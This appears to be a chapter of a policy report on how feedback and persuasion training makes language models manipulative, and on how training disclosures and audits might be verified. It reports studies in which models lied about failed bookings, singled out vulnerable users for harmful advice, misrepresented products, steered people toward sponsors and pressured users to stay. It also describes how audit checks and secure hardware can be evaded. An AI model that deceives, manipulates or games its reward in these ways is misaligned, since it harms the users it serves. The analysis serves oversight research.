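Several months before the GPT‑4o update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) had reported much worse behaviour in simulation. Williams and colleagues started with Llama‑3‑8B‑Instruct, a small Meta model with safety training, and used other language models to play its users. The simulated users rated each conversation, and the researchers repeatedly retrained the model on those ratings until the ratings stopped rising.

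Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, the model tried to book a trip with a tool that failed, and users could not see the failure. They gave poor ratings when the model admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had gone through or to ask whether they really wanted to travel in bad weather. In therapy-style conversations, it encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or steal. When people asked for advice about a risky choice, it left out the drawbacks.

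In these first runs, every simulated user would reward a harmful reply. Because that is unrealistic for therapy, Williams and colleagues reduced the share of such users in that setting to 2 per cent. The model learned to recognise them from hints about their character and encouraged their harmful impulses, while giving the other 98 per cent suitable advice. It scored no worse than the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. The team also trained a version in which such users made up 10 per cent of the total, and let it write out its reasoning before replying. That reasoning nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

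The result depends on an assumption about users, because the researchers' own prompts determined which replies the simulated users would reward. Williams and colleagues call one of their settings unrealistic, and their main model was small even in 2024, although they found similar behaviour in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. They showed that if some users reward harmful answers and reveal who they are, training can teach a model to identify and exploit them, but they did not show that real users behave this way.

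Later evidence suggests that some do. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined real conversations with Anthropic's Claude for "disempowerment potential", the risk that the assistant will distort the user's beliefs, replace their moral judgement or take over their decisions. In a sample of 1.5 million conversations from December 2025, about 1 in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, most often because Claude validated what the user already believed. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a thumbs-up more often than the baseline. Users choose whether to leave a rating, and each rating covers a whole conversation, so this comparison cannot show which replies they approved of. Still, a developer who trained on those ratings without filtering them could be rewarding conversations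 that put users at risk of disempowerment.

Developers also cannot count on users to give sycophantic replies lower ratings. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), participants worked through problems with two chatbots, one more sycophantic than the other, and largely failed to notice how sycophancy affected the replies. One participant thought he had done worse with the more sycophantic chatbot because he had asked it uninformed questions.

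In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) found a similar pattern in competitive settings. They trained two small models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users, and told them to stay truthful. Misrepresentation, disinformation or other harmful content increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and measure. One model began to describe a watch case as silicone, although the product description never mentioned the material. The absolute rates were mostly low. For example, misrepresentation in one model's sales pitches rose from 0.91 to 1.43 per cent, although the pitches won hardly any more customers. In the tenth combination, disinformation in the other model's social media posts fell after training.

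These later studies support the mechanism but don't confirm every fear about it. Meta's live test is the closest real counterpart to Williams and colleagues' experiment, and its most visible result was a cheerful model that said goodbye too often. Meta also used a safety reward in training, which may explain some of the difference. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) describes a possible loop in which agreeable replies bring users back and draw out private details, which makes users easier to steer, but it cautions that existing studies do not establish the whole loop. No published experiment described here has shown ordinary training on live feedback producing the targeted cruelty of the simulated therapist.

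### What happened when researchers trained for persuasion

Training a model with a reward can also make it less accurate when nobody has asked for falsehoods. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for a particular side. Participants rated their agreement with a political position out of 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

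To make the models more persuasive, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. In conversations with real people, the system then drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest prediction, a method called best-of-N sampling. On open models, this selection increased the shift in opinion by 2.32 percentage points. It also reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points, although the reward model had been trained only to predict changes of opinion. The gain in persuasion was smaller on leading commercial models, at about 0.63 points, possibly because their drafts were more alike.

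The falsehoods seem to have been a by-product. Models persuaded people mainly by making many checkable claims, and the reward model favoured replies with more of them. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it produced more false claims but did not become significantly more persuasive. The training method also mattered. Fine-tuning the open models on persuasive conversations, without the reward model, raised their accuracy by 4.89 points and did not make them detectably more persuasive.

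The largest change came from training that Hackenburg and colleagues did not control. They compared the August 2024 and March 2025 versions of GPT‑4o, which they believed to be the same size. The newer version shifted opinions by 3.50 points more, and its share of accurate claims was 12.53 points lower. Outsiders cannot see what OpenAI changed, but it may not have been aiming at persuasion. A general preference for fuller answers might have been enough, since the newer version made far more claims when the researchers told it to argue with information.

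Much of this persuasion was not manipulation, because presenting evidence engages a person's reasoning, although false evidence that the listener cannot check comes close to manipulation. The participants were also paid, and the models were instructed to persuade, which an ordinary assistant is not. Personalising the arguments added only 0.43 points, so the targeting that worked so well on simulated therapy patients did little to change political opinions. The figures come from models available by May 2025, and the title of *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) suggests that the figures may now be too low.

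### Whether careful design can prevent it

A developer can truthfully deny any intent to manipulate and still release a model that manipulates. In April 2025, OpenAI's written policy discouraged a behaviour that its training had strengthened. An investigator who read every memo at such a company might find only good intentions.

Developers can reply that this is an engineering problem that careful reward design and monitoring will solve. Good evidence supports part of that reply. OpenAI withdrew its update within days, then added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking launches over bad behaviour even when the metrics look good. Shapira and colleagues also derived the smallest correction to the reward that stops training from making a model more sycophantic than it was. The correction penalises answers that agree with a user's false belief, and they cite earlier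 experiments in which similar penalties worked.

But the penalty needs a detector that can recognise such agreement during training. Shapira and colleagues warn that it is hard to tell neutrality from soft endorsement, and that training against an imperfect detector may teach the model to exploit the detector's mistakes. The penalty also covers only the fault it defines, so a model that never endorsed a false belief could still keep the sleepless user talking past midnight.

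Williams and colleagues used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, which helped in several settings. In the booking setting, this stopped the model from lying about successful bookings, but it learned to talk users out of the trip instead, which is harder to notice. Mixing in standard safety data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up three-quarters of the training set. It did improve the model's scores on safety tests, so a developer relying on those scores would have become more confident in a model that was still harmful.

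Adjusting the weights reduces the problem but does not remove it. Meta's version with the lower weight on hearts avoided the repeated goodbyes but still used the word "bye" almost three times as often as the baseline. Han and colleagues call full prevention an open problem. A developer could stop using live feedback and rely on written rules or on other models as judges. This would avoid some human biases but discard useful information, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. Williams and colleagues argue that paid raters and AI judges can be fooled too, although a model with no information about its rater cannot tailor its tactics to that person.

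Careful design can make unintended manipulation rarer, and monitoring can end it sooner, but both work best on faults that are already known or easy to see. OpenAI caught the GPT‑4o problem quickly because the flattery was blatant and reached a huge number of people at once. A pull of 0.25 standard deviations would be much harder to notice, and whether tests could detect it would depend on how many conversations they sampled. A model that misbehaved with only 2 per cent of users might draw few complaints and score well on average, but with 500 million weekly users it would affect ten million people.

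## Disclosing training data and objectives, and proving the disclosure true

In April 2025 users could tell that ChatGPT had begun to flatter them, but not that OpenAI had added thumbs-up ratings to the model's reward, which the company's records would have shown. To check a claim such as "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT", an outsider would need the post-training data (the examples and conversations that shape a model after pretraining), the instructions for writers and raters, the reward model's inputs and their weights, the metrics used in live experiments, the launch criteria and the system prompts.

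### What companies have to publish

Since 2 August 2025, companies that put a new general-purpose AI model on the EU market have had to publish a summary of its training content, using the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The form covers every stage of training, including fine-tuning and alignment, but it would probably not have revealed the change to GPT‑4o. Companies must answer yes or no to whether they trained on users' interactions with the model, and name the products the data came from. A company that rewarded its chatbot for thumbs-up ratings and one that used transcripts to correct arithmetic mistakes could give identical answers.

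Other parts of the form are just as coarse. Companies need only give a general description of data that hired workers label. They report the amount of text by ticking one of three boxes, and the middle one covers 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), so adding thousands of sales conversations would not change the answer. The Commission chose this level of detail to help people enforce their rights, particularly over copyright and personal data, without exposing how companies select data and train models.

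Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for these summaries in January 2026. They found four, all from smaller developers, and a similar document from Microsoft that was not labelled as a summary. They found none from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. The EU's AI Office could not penalise anyone until its enforcement powers began in August 2026, and companies have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models released before the rule took effect.

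The researchers graded the five documents against 242 criteria. The Swiss AI Initiative's summary of its Apertus models scored highest on transparency, at 93 per cent. Microsoft's document scored lowest, at 33 per cent, and had no section on user data. Only 14 of the criteria concern user data, and a company can earn a high grade by filling in the form well without disclosing what its training rewarded. The AI Office can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the rule. But the European Commission says the office will not check whether a company trained on any specific content.

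California's training data transparency law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the law firm Goodwin (2026), developers must post high-level summaries of their datasets, covering 12 categories of information, for systems released since January 2022. Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law* (2026) lists some of what they must describe, including where the data came from, when they collected it, and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. A developer could disclose all of this without mentioning what its reward model favours.

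### What they publish by choice

Most companies volunteer little more. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each of which a company meets by disclosing a particular fact. The average score was 41, down from 58 in 2024. It fell partly because the team made many indicators stricter and kept only nine unchanged, but the team also found that some companies had stopped publishing information they used to publish. IBM scored 95, Anthropic 46 (one passage of the paper gives 43), Google 41, OpenAI 35 and xAI 14.

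The total scores hide how little some companies disclose about how they build their models. Of the 34 indicators on the resources and methods used to build a model, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each met at most three. Anthropic's three all concerned how it acquires data, so it earned nothing for describing its training objectives. Companies were much more open about how they want their models to behave, meeting 67 per cent of the indicators on that subject. Anthropic met all of them, including one for publishing the default system prompt of at least one product.

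OpenAI makes a similar distinction when it calls the Model Spec "an interface, not an implementation" and says the document is not a full account of its training. Model cards, the documents that companies publish alongside a new model, do not give a full account either. Wan and colleagues found that they often omit even basic facts such as the model's size.

| What an outsider needs | EU form | 2025 Transparency Index |
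|---|---|---|
| Post-training data | General description by type of source | Five largest sources of each type |
| Instructions for writers and raters | Nothing | Instructions behind the main human-made data |
| Reward-model inputs and weights | Whether user or synthetic data went into training | A description of each stage's objective, without weights |
| Metrics in live experiments | Nothing | Nothing |
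| Launch criteria | Nothing | Thresholds for unacceptable risk |
| System prompts | Nothing | The default prompt of one product |

A company could therefore score 100 on the index and fill in the EU form perfectly while choosing every release by session length. Outsiders rarely see live-experiment metrics or reward weights, and when these are disclosed, it is usually outside the index and the form. OpenAI described its thumbs-up signal in a post-mortem, and Meta's researchers published the weights they gave to hearts in a scientific paper.

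Releasing the model itself is of limited help. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe required by the standard definition of open-source AI. Anyone can download and test such a model, but the download does not include the scoring system used to train it.

### Why companies keep their objectives secret

Companies most often cite trade secrets to justify not disclosing training data. In December 2025 xAI sued to block California's training data transparency law, and Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes its argument that datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public". Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law*, explains that the company relies on the US Constitution's protections of property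 (Fifth Amendment) and against compelled speech (First Amendment).

In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend California's training-data transparency law, AB 2013, while xAI's case against it continues. According to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026), the judge found that xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. The case then went to an appeals court. CAIDP, a group that supports the law, notes in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* that Anthropic and OpenAI were already working to comply.

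Protecting trade secrets is a good reason to withhold a complete training recipe, since a rival who obtained the fine-tuning data and reward weights could copy months of work. It is a much weaker reason to withhold evidence for the claims at issue here, which are mostly that a developer did not use certain data or objectives. A company that discloses its launch metrics and shows that session length is not among them gives competitors very little.

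Privacy is an obstacle to publishing post-training data, which may include users' conversations about their health or marriages. Rater instructions and launch criteria contain no personal details, so this obstacle does not apply to them. Companies can also argue that published scoring rules invite gaming. If the blanket retailer knew which ratings a reward model learned from, it could pay people to supply them. That risk justifies keeping filters and precise weights confidential, but not concealing that ratings are used at all, since users can already see the thumbs-up button.

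Some reasons for withholding information are less flattering to developers. Wan and colleagues point out that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their data, and that reporting a model's risks could expose them to more lawsuits. Customers' bargaining power also seems to matter. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses scored more than twice as high on average as those that serve both businesses and consumers. A bank can demand documents before it signs a contract to build on a model, but an individual chatbot user cannot. IBM's score shows that near-complete disclosure is possible, but IBM probably had less to protect than the developers of the largest models, since it put the total cost of its model at about $10 million.

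Companies are also engaging less with the index. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30 per cent of the companies the team contacted agreed to submit a report, compared with 74 per cent the year before. One that declined said its staff were too busy.

### Keeping human weaknesses out of the data

Even a full disclosure only shows what went into a model. In *Here's How To Stop AI From Manipulating Us* (Noema magazine, November 2025), the law professor Martin Skladany proposes to restrict what goes in. He wants legislators to ban the use of behavioural economics and neuroscience research as training data. The ban would cover work on loss aversion (people's tendency to feel losses more keenly than equal gains), anchoring, framing, and how time pressure and rewards affect decisions. He calls such bans "datarails", by analogy with the guardrails that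 limit a model's output.

His main argument is that developers who rely on output controls must respond to each new trick users discover, while a dataset is fixed and can be searched before training begins. He expects companies to object that retraining is impractical, and replies that it is expensive but possible. To the objection that a model might infer human weaknesses from ordinary writing, he answers that this is no excuse for supplying the research now. He would allow exceptions for specialised medical and educational systems, with the educational ones kept separate from other AI programs.

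The proposal has some appeal for dangerous technical knowledge. Instructions for building a nuclear weapon, for example, appear in few documents and are hard to reinvent, and Skladany says they are already kept out. But manipulation is common in novels, advertisements and family arguments, so a model can learn to write "only two left at this price" without having read a paper on loss aversion.

The evidence on training also suggests that a model's training objective matters more than the texts it learns from. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, rewarding open models for persuasion made them more persuasive, while fine-tuning them on persuasive conversations had no detectable effect. The experiments didn't test the effect of psychology textbooks, however, and all the models had probably absorbed some psychology in pretraining. Settling the question would require an experiment with filtered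 pretraining data.

The ban would also make assistants less useful to users. Much of what is known about sleep comes from neuroscience, so a general assistant trained under the ban could give less help to the man who cannot sleep. It would be worse at explaining why a countdown timer on a mattress website makes him want to buy. A narrower rule against fine-tuning on sales transcripts, or against rewarding session length, would avoid these problems and address the mechanism more directly.

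Skladany suggests that companies document their compliance and disclose a random sample of their data, and that governments offer bounties to hackers who find banned knowledge in a model. Random samples estimate large proportions well but often miss rare items. If one document in 100,000 broke the rule, a sample of 10,000 would contain no such documents about 90 per cent of the time. The inspector would also have to trust that the sample came from the data the company actually used, which is a problem for every kind of disclosure.

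### Fixing the record with a hash

Cryptography offers a partial answer, beginning with the hash function, a public procedure that turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, changing a single letter gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files that share a string. A company makes a hash commitment by publishing the string while keeping the file private. If it later shows the file to an auditor, the auditor can recompute the string and confirm that the file hasn't changed. When the contents would be easy to guess, the company adds a random number to the file before computing the string, so that nobody can work out the contents by trial and error.

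A developer could already use this method for its launch criteria. It would write down which metrics will decide a live experiment, publish a hash of the document, and then run the experiment. If it later replaced "longest sessions" with "fewest complaints", the auditor would notice. However, the hash proves only that the document existed and stayed the same. The team might have ignored it, or kept a second document with the real criteria.

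### Proving which data produced a model

For training data, the harder task is to show that the disclosed file was used to train the finished model. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a protocol for this. The developer gives a trusted verifier a transcript of the training run, containing the data, code, settings and checkpoints (copies of the model's weights saved during training). The verifier then tests whether that data could have produced those checkpoints.

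A dishonest developer might try to invent a history that ends in the right weights. To prevent this, the protocol ties the run to the data before it starts. The developer hashes every data item, joins the hashes together with a random number r of its own choosing, and hashes the result:

seed = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r)

Here H is the hash function, d₁ to dₐ are the data items and ∘ means joining strings end to end. The seed determines the model's random starting weights and the order in which it is trained on the data. If the developer later alters one item, the seed changes, and the new order no longer matches the checkpoints. The seed also determines which items the developer must hold back from training, for use as a comparison.

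The verifier then does four things:

1. It recomputes the seed and checks the starting weights and the order of the data.
2. It tests whether each checkpoint has a fresh memory of the data that supposedly came just before it.
3. It measures how far the weights moved between checkpoints and looks for unusual jumps.
4. It retrains the model on a few suspicious segments and compares the results with the reported checkpoints, allowing for small differences between machines.

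The memory test relies on a pattern that Choi and colleagues found in their experiments. A model predicts text unusually well just after training on it, and the advantage then fades. They measure it as

memorisation = average loss on held-back data − loss on this item

where loss is a measure of how badly the model predicts. For an honest transcript, memorisation of a segment is on average highest at the checkpoint immediately after it. The verifier can check this with 1 per cent of the data. At that rate, the new tests cost about 1.3 per cent as much computation as the original training, with any retraining on top.

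Choi and colleagues tried the protocol on a version of GPT‑2 with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and tested parts of it on models with up to 1 billion. The protocol detected when a developer had joined two training runs together to hide the early data of the second, because the weights changed abruptly at the join and the later checkpoints showed no memorization of the earlier data. It also detected invented checkpoints, which showed no memorization of recent data. It could also detect when a developer had skipped even a small part of the data it claimed to have used.

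Secretly added data is more relevant to manipulation, and harder to detect. The memory test cannot find it, because the verifier does not know what to look for. In the experiments, adding 50 per cent more text of the same kind to one segment, or 5 per cent of a different kind, moved the weights unusually far, and retraining the segment exposed the difference. But a modest addition to a few segments would go undetected, and a few thousand sales conversations are a tiny addition to a pretraining run. According to the paper, a developer might also disguise larger additions by secretly changing the training settings.

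The protocol also does not work for reinforcement learning, the stage at which thumbs-up ratings changed GPT‑4o. The model generates its own training data during this stage, so the developer cannot hash the data in advance. Developers typically train the reward model on a fixed set of ratings, so the protocol might in principle verify that part, although Choi and colleagues did not try it.

The checks also don't detect selection between versions. The random number r lets a developer run several experiments on the same data, which is a legitimate practice. But a company could train five models honestly, test them on live users and release the one with the longest sessions, and the transcript for that model would pass every check.

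### Zero-knowledge proofs and secure hardware

The verifier in this protocol sees the company's data, code and weights, which few companies would hand to an outsider without strict controls. A zero-knowledge proof would avoid this, because it is a mathematical proof that a computation was carried out correctly, which anyone can check without learning the private inputs. A developer could publish hashes of its dataset and its finished model, and prove that running a stated training program on that dataset produces that model.

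The difficulty is the computation needed to make the proof. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh and colleagues, 2024) proved the training of an image classifier with 10 million parameters. Each training step took about 15 minutes to prove, although checking the finished proof took a fraction of a second. At that speed, the 18,000 steps of the GPT‑2 experiment would take about six months to prove. The classifier was also a twelfth of the size of the GPT‑2 model and used far less data in each step. *zkLoRA* (2025) reached models with 13 billion parameters by proving a kind of fine-tuning that needs less computation, because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains only small additions to them. The result is useful because this kind of fine-tuning could add a sales habit to a finished model, but the proof does not cover pretraining.

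Secure hardware is much faster. The processor runs a program in protected memory and signs a statement of which program it ran, using a key the manufacturer built in. Nvidia has offered this on its AI chips since the H100 generation. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA H100 GPU* (Zhu et al., 2024) reports a slowdown of less than 7 per cent for typical queries and almost none for a model with 70 billion parameters. However, the tests covered models answering questions, and training across thousands of chips also requires protecting the traffic between them.

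The signature is only as trustworthy as the chip that produces it. In October 2025, researchers used an attack called TEE.fail to extract the keys that sign such statements, using a device that cost less than $1,000 and was attached to a server's memory. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which is reassuring for a hospital renting a server from a reputable cloud company. But an AI developer may own the machines it trains on, and the developer is the party under suspicion. Using hardware that is kept in someone else's building or sealed by a verifier would help.

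### Traits that do not show in the data

A true disclosure can still mislead its readers. Someone who had seen Meta's reward weights in advance would probably not have predicted the repeated goodbyes. Reading the training data has a similar weakness, because data can carry a trait that no reader would recognise.

*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) showed that training data can pass a trait from one model to another without visibly containing it. The researchers instructed a small OpenAI model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They discarded any output that was not a plain list and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on the rest. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent before fine-tuning. In another experiment, the model that wrote the numbers had harmful tendencies, and the copy trained on its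 numbers picked up some of them, even though the researchers had removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666.

The effect largely disappeared when the two models had different origins. The researchers explain this with a mathematical result. If two models start from the same weights, a small enough training step on anything the first model writes will move the second towards the first. They did not test whether a habit of prolonging conversations spreads this way, but the result is not specific to owls. Balcells Obeso and colleagues (October 2026) found more generally that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

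This makes the source of synthetic data as important as its content, since developers often train new models on the output of their own earlier ones. The EU form requires companies to name any model already on the market that generated training data, but accepts a general description of their own unreleased models. An auditor trying to rule out an inherited habit would have to test the older model too, and might need the company's permission to use it.

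## Testing whether a model manipulates

Reading the training data would not reveal every habit a model has learned, so outsiders also need to test the finished model. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* calls the test results behavioural evidence, distinct from process evidence about how a developer works, and finds significant gaps in both.

Propensity tests count manipulative tactics in transcripts, usually with another language model as the judge. Efficacy tests measure changes in people, which is closer to what users worry about, but they require human participants, and researchers cannot ethically cause those participants serious harm to find out whether a model could.

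### Whether more tactics mean more influence

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) ran both kinds of test on Gemini 3 Pro, a model made by their employer, Google DeepMind. They recruited 10,101 people (3,749 in the United States, 3,590 in Britain and 2,762 in India) for nine experiments on public policy, finance and health.

Participants first rated their opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third then read cards that favoured one side. The others exchanged at least five messages with Gemini, which had hidden instructions in its system prompt to argue for one side. One version of the prompt also listed specific manipulative tactics for Gemini to use, while the other listed none and prohibited deception and invented facts.

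To test whether people would act on their views, the researchers offered them choices that seemed to cost money. In the policy experiments, participants could sign a petition and donate part of a $3 bonus to a civic group. In the finance experiments, they divided an imaginary $1,000 between a safe fund and a risky one, and could then stake a $1 bonus on their choice. In the health experiments, they compared two food supplements and could give up some of their bonus for a trial. They could also ask to speak to a financial or health adviser. The groups, funds and supplements were all invented, and the researchers told participants this afterwards.

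The study counted four outcomes:

- a stronger version of the opinion a person already held
- a switch to the other side
- a commitment in principle, such as signing the petition
- a commitment of money

Talking to Gemini usually influenced people more than reading the cards did. In finance, both versions made people more likely to switch sides and to stake their bonus. In public policy, both beat the cards on every outcome except donations. In health, however, the version without instructions to manipulate strengthened people's views less often than the cards did. The researchers suggest that safety training on health topics may have made Gemini's replies less engaging, and that the health cards, which they presented as reviews from a focus group, may have been unusually persuasive.

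To measure propensity, the researchers used a language model to search Gemini's replies for eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to guilt or fear, false promises and false urgency. They had validated this judge only on public policy, so they measured propensity only in that domain. At least one tactic appeared in 30.3 per cent of replies when Gemini was instructed to manipulate, compared with 8.8 per cent when it was not. However, the instructions made no significant difference to any of the four policy outcomes. They made Gemini better at strengthening opinions in finance and at changing them in health.

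Some tactics may have backfired. People were less likely to move towards Gemini's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it maligned other groups or made the person doubt their surroundings. These are only correlations, and the researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons. Gemini may also have used guilt mainly with people who were already resisting.

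In both versions, Gemini had a hidden goal, which an ordinary assistant should not have, so the 8.8 per cent figure is not its everyday rate of manipulation. The efficacy results also include fair persuasion, since someone who changed their mind because Gemini explained a fund clearly would count as a success. Results from one country may not apply elsewhere. Outcomes in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons.

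A smaller experiment also found that a hidden goal mattered more than the tactics used to pursue it. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, asked 233 people to imagine buying something, such as a fitness tracker, or handling an emotional problem, such as a conflict with a friend. Each scenario had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options, discussed them with an assistant built on GPT‑4o for at least ten turns, and rated them again. One assistant was neutral. A second had a hidden goal. It would get 100 points for steering the person to a particular harmful option and none if they chose the good one. A third had the same goal and a list of established manipulation strategies.

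In the emotional problems, people moved to a harmful option in about 42 per cent of cases with either manipulative assistant, compared with 13 per cent with the neutral one. For purchases, the rate was about 60 per cent with either manipulative assistant. The paper reports the neutral assistant's rate as 28 per cent in its results and 36 per cent in its abstract, but the gap is large with both figures. The list of strategies made no significant difference to these rates. At least three-quarters of the people who talked to a manipulative assistant described it as helpful.

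The choices were hypothetical, and the assistants received each participant's personality scores, so the exact percentages would probably differ for real purchases. Still, both studies suggest that an auditor who only counts guilt trips and false deadlines could pass a model that steers people effectively by other means. For example, the blanket recommendation described earlier might not use any tactic on an auditor's list.

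### When the tactic itself does the work

Manipulative tactics can have a clear effect of their own when the aim is to keep someone talking. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied how companion apps reply when a user says goodbye. They had GPT‑4o play the user, exchange four pairs of messages with each chatbot and then say it was leaving. They collected 200 replies from each of six apps.

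Across five of the six apps, 37.4 per cent of replies contained at least one manipulative tactic, such as complaining that the user was leaving too soon or hinting at something they would miss. The rates were 59 per cent for PolyBuzz, 57 for Talkie, 31 for Replika, 26.5 for Character.ai and 13.5 for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing and is run by a public benefit corporation, produced no manipulative replies.

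Chai had the lowest rate of the five, although its developer had published a method for rewarding chatbots when users wrote back. The company may have changed its training since 2023, and its bots may hold attention in ways that do not appear when users say goodbye. It is unsafe to infer a company's training objective from one kind of reply.

De Freitas and colleagues then tested some of these tactics on people. In one experiment, 1,161 American adults talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes and said goodbye. Those who received a polite farewell stayed for 16 more seconds on average. Those who read "before you go, I want to say one more thing" stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages, compared with 0.23 in the polite group. A plea that the chatbot existed solely for the user kept people for another 42 seconds.

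The groups differed only in the chatbot's reply to the goodbye, so this is good evidence that the reply caused the delay. The analysis pointed to curiosity and anger, not enjoyment, as the reasons people stayed. In a sample of the longer conversations, about three-quarters of people repeated that they wanted to leave. In a later experiment, the same tactics made people more inclined to stop using an app. A company that judged the tactics by minutes per session might still keep them, at least until it noticed customers leaving.

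### Models told to favour a sponsor

Selling is another behaviour that tests can provoke. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, set out seven situations in which a company's interests conflict with a user's:

1. A sponsored product costs more than an equally good alternative.
2. A customer has already chosen a product from a company that is not a sponsor.
3. The model could describe the sponsored product in misleadingly favourable terms.
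4. The model could hide the sponsorship.
5. The model could hide a drawback, such as the price.
6. A sponsor sells a service that the model could provide itself.
7. The sponsored service would probably harm the user.

The paper's main experiment put 23 models in the role of an assistant on a flight-booking site. A customer wanted to fly to Mumbai, and the model was given two similar flights, one sponsored at $1,200 to $1,500 and one unsponsored at $500 to $699. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended the sponsored flight in 83 per cent of runs. The rate was 50 per cent for GPT‑5.1, 37 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro and 28 per cent for Claude 4.5 Opus, and 18 of the 23 models exceeded 50 per cent. The paper describes the sponsored flight as nearly twice the price, although these ranges make it slightly more than twice on average.

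The researchers prompted the models to favour sponsors. In one of the three system prompts, they asked the model to "prioritize displaying flights" from sponsoring airlines. In another, they asked it to guide customers towards buying from those airlines, and in the third, they told it that company guidelines recommended favouring them. Wu and colleagues call these suggestions rather than orders, because the model could still recommend the cheaper flight. The 83 per cent figure therefore measures how often Grok followed a business's suggestion at a customer's expense. It does not show that Grok favours sponsors when nobody has mentioned them.

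A model can also score high without its developer breaking a promise. OpenAI's Model Spec allows a shop to steer customers towards its own products, so GPT‑5.1 could recommend the more expensive flight without clearly violating the Spec. OpenAI's promise that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers concerns a different arrangement. According to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026), the ads that assistant makers officially document are mostly clearly labelled units. To test OpenAI's promise about ads, someone would have to compare ChatGPT's answers with and without an advertiser's money at stake.

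The other results are harder to excuse as ordinary salesmanship. When models brought up a sponsored flight that the customer had not asked for, they failed to disclose the sponsorship about 65 per cent of the time on average. In a separate test, the user was in financial trouble, and the system prompt told models to promote payday lenders only where this was necessary for the user's benefit. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never suggested the loans, while every other model tested did so at least 60 per cent of the time.

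Claude did not do best on every measure. When it mentioned a sponsored flight, it almost always failed to disclose the sponsorship. Even when told to act only in the customer's interest, GPT‑5.1 and GPT‑5 Mini often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90 per cent of the time. A business that relied on such an instruction in its system prompt would need to test whether it worked.

A replication, *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026), confirmed the main pattern but also showed how easily errors in judging can distort such numbers. It repeated the tests on ten open models and two older OpenAI ones. The open models recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9 per cent of runs on average, with rates from 17 to 81 per cent. A first attempt had measured only 4.7 per cent, because the judging model ran out of space before reaching a verdict. Another error made it look as though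 models hid their sponsorship only 3 per cent of the time, because the judge had read their private reasoning, where the word "sponsoring" appeared. The original paper's description gave no warning of either problem.

Maier and colleagues also found a simple defence. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, the open models' rate fell to 1.0 per cent and the OpenAI models' rate to zero. This helps people who suspect a bias and know what to compare, but not someone who asks about sleep without realising that a blanket maker has an interest in the answer.

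### Benchmarks and developers' own tests

Other tests give models a fixed set of prompts and score the replies. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) used 660 prompts to test for six "dark patterns", a term from web design for features that push people into doing things they did not intend. Three language models judged the replies of 14 models, all from 2024 or earlier, and found a dark pattern in 48 per cent of the replies. The models' averages ranged from 30 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61 per cent for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B.

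The researchers wrote the prompts to provoke bad behaviour, so that average does not measure how often models manipulate people in normal use. One of its six categories is also willingness to produce harmful content, such as advice on committing crimes. The separate categories are more informative. Brand bias, or favouring the developer's own products, appeared in 29 per cent of replies to the relevant prompts, and sycophancy in 13 per cent. "User retention" appeared in 77 per cent, but the benchmark defines it as trying to build a sense of friendship with the user, which is broader than pleading with them to stay.

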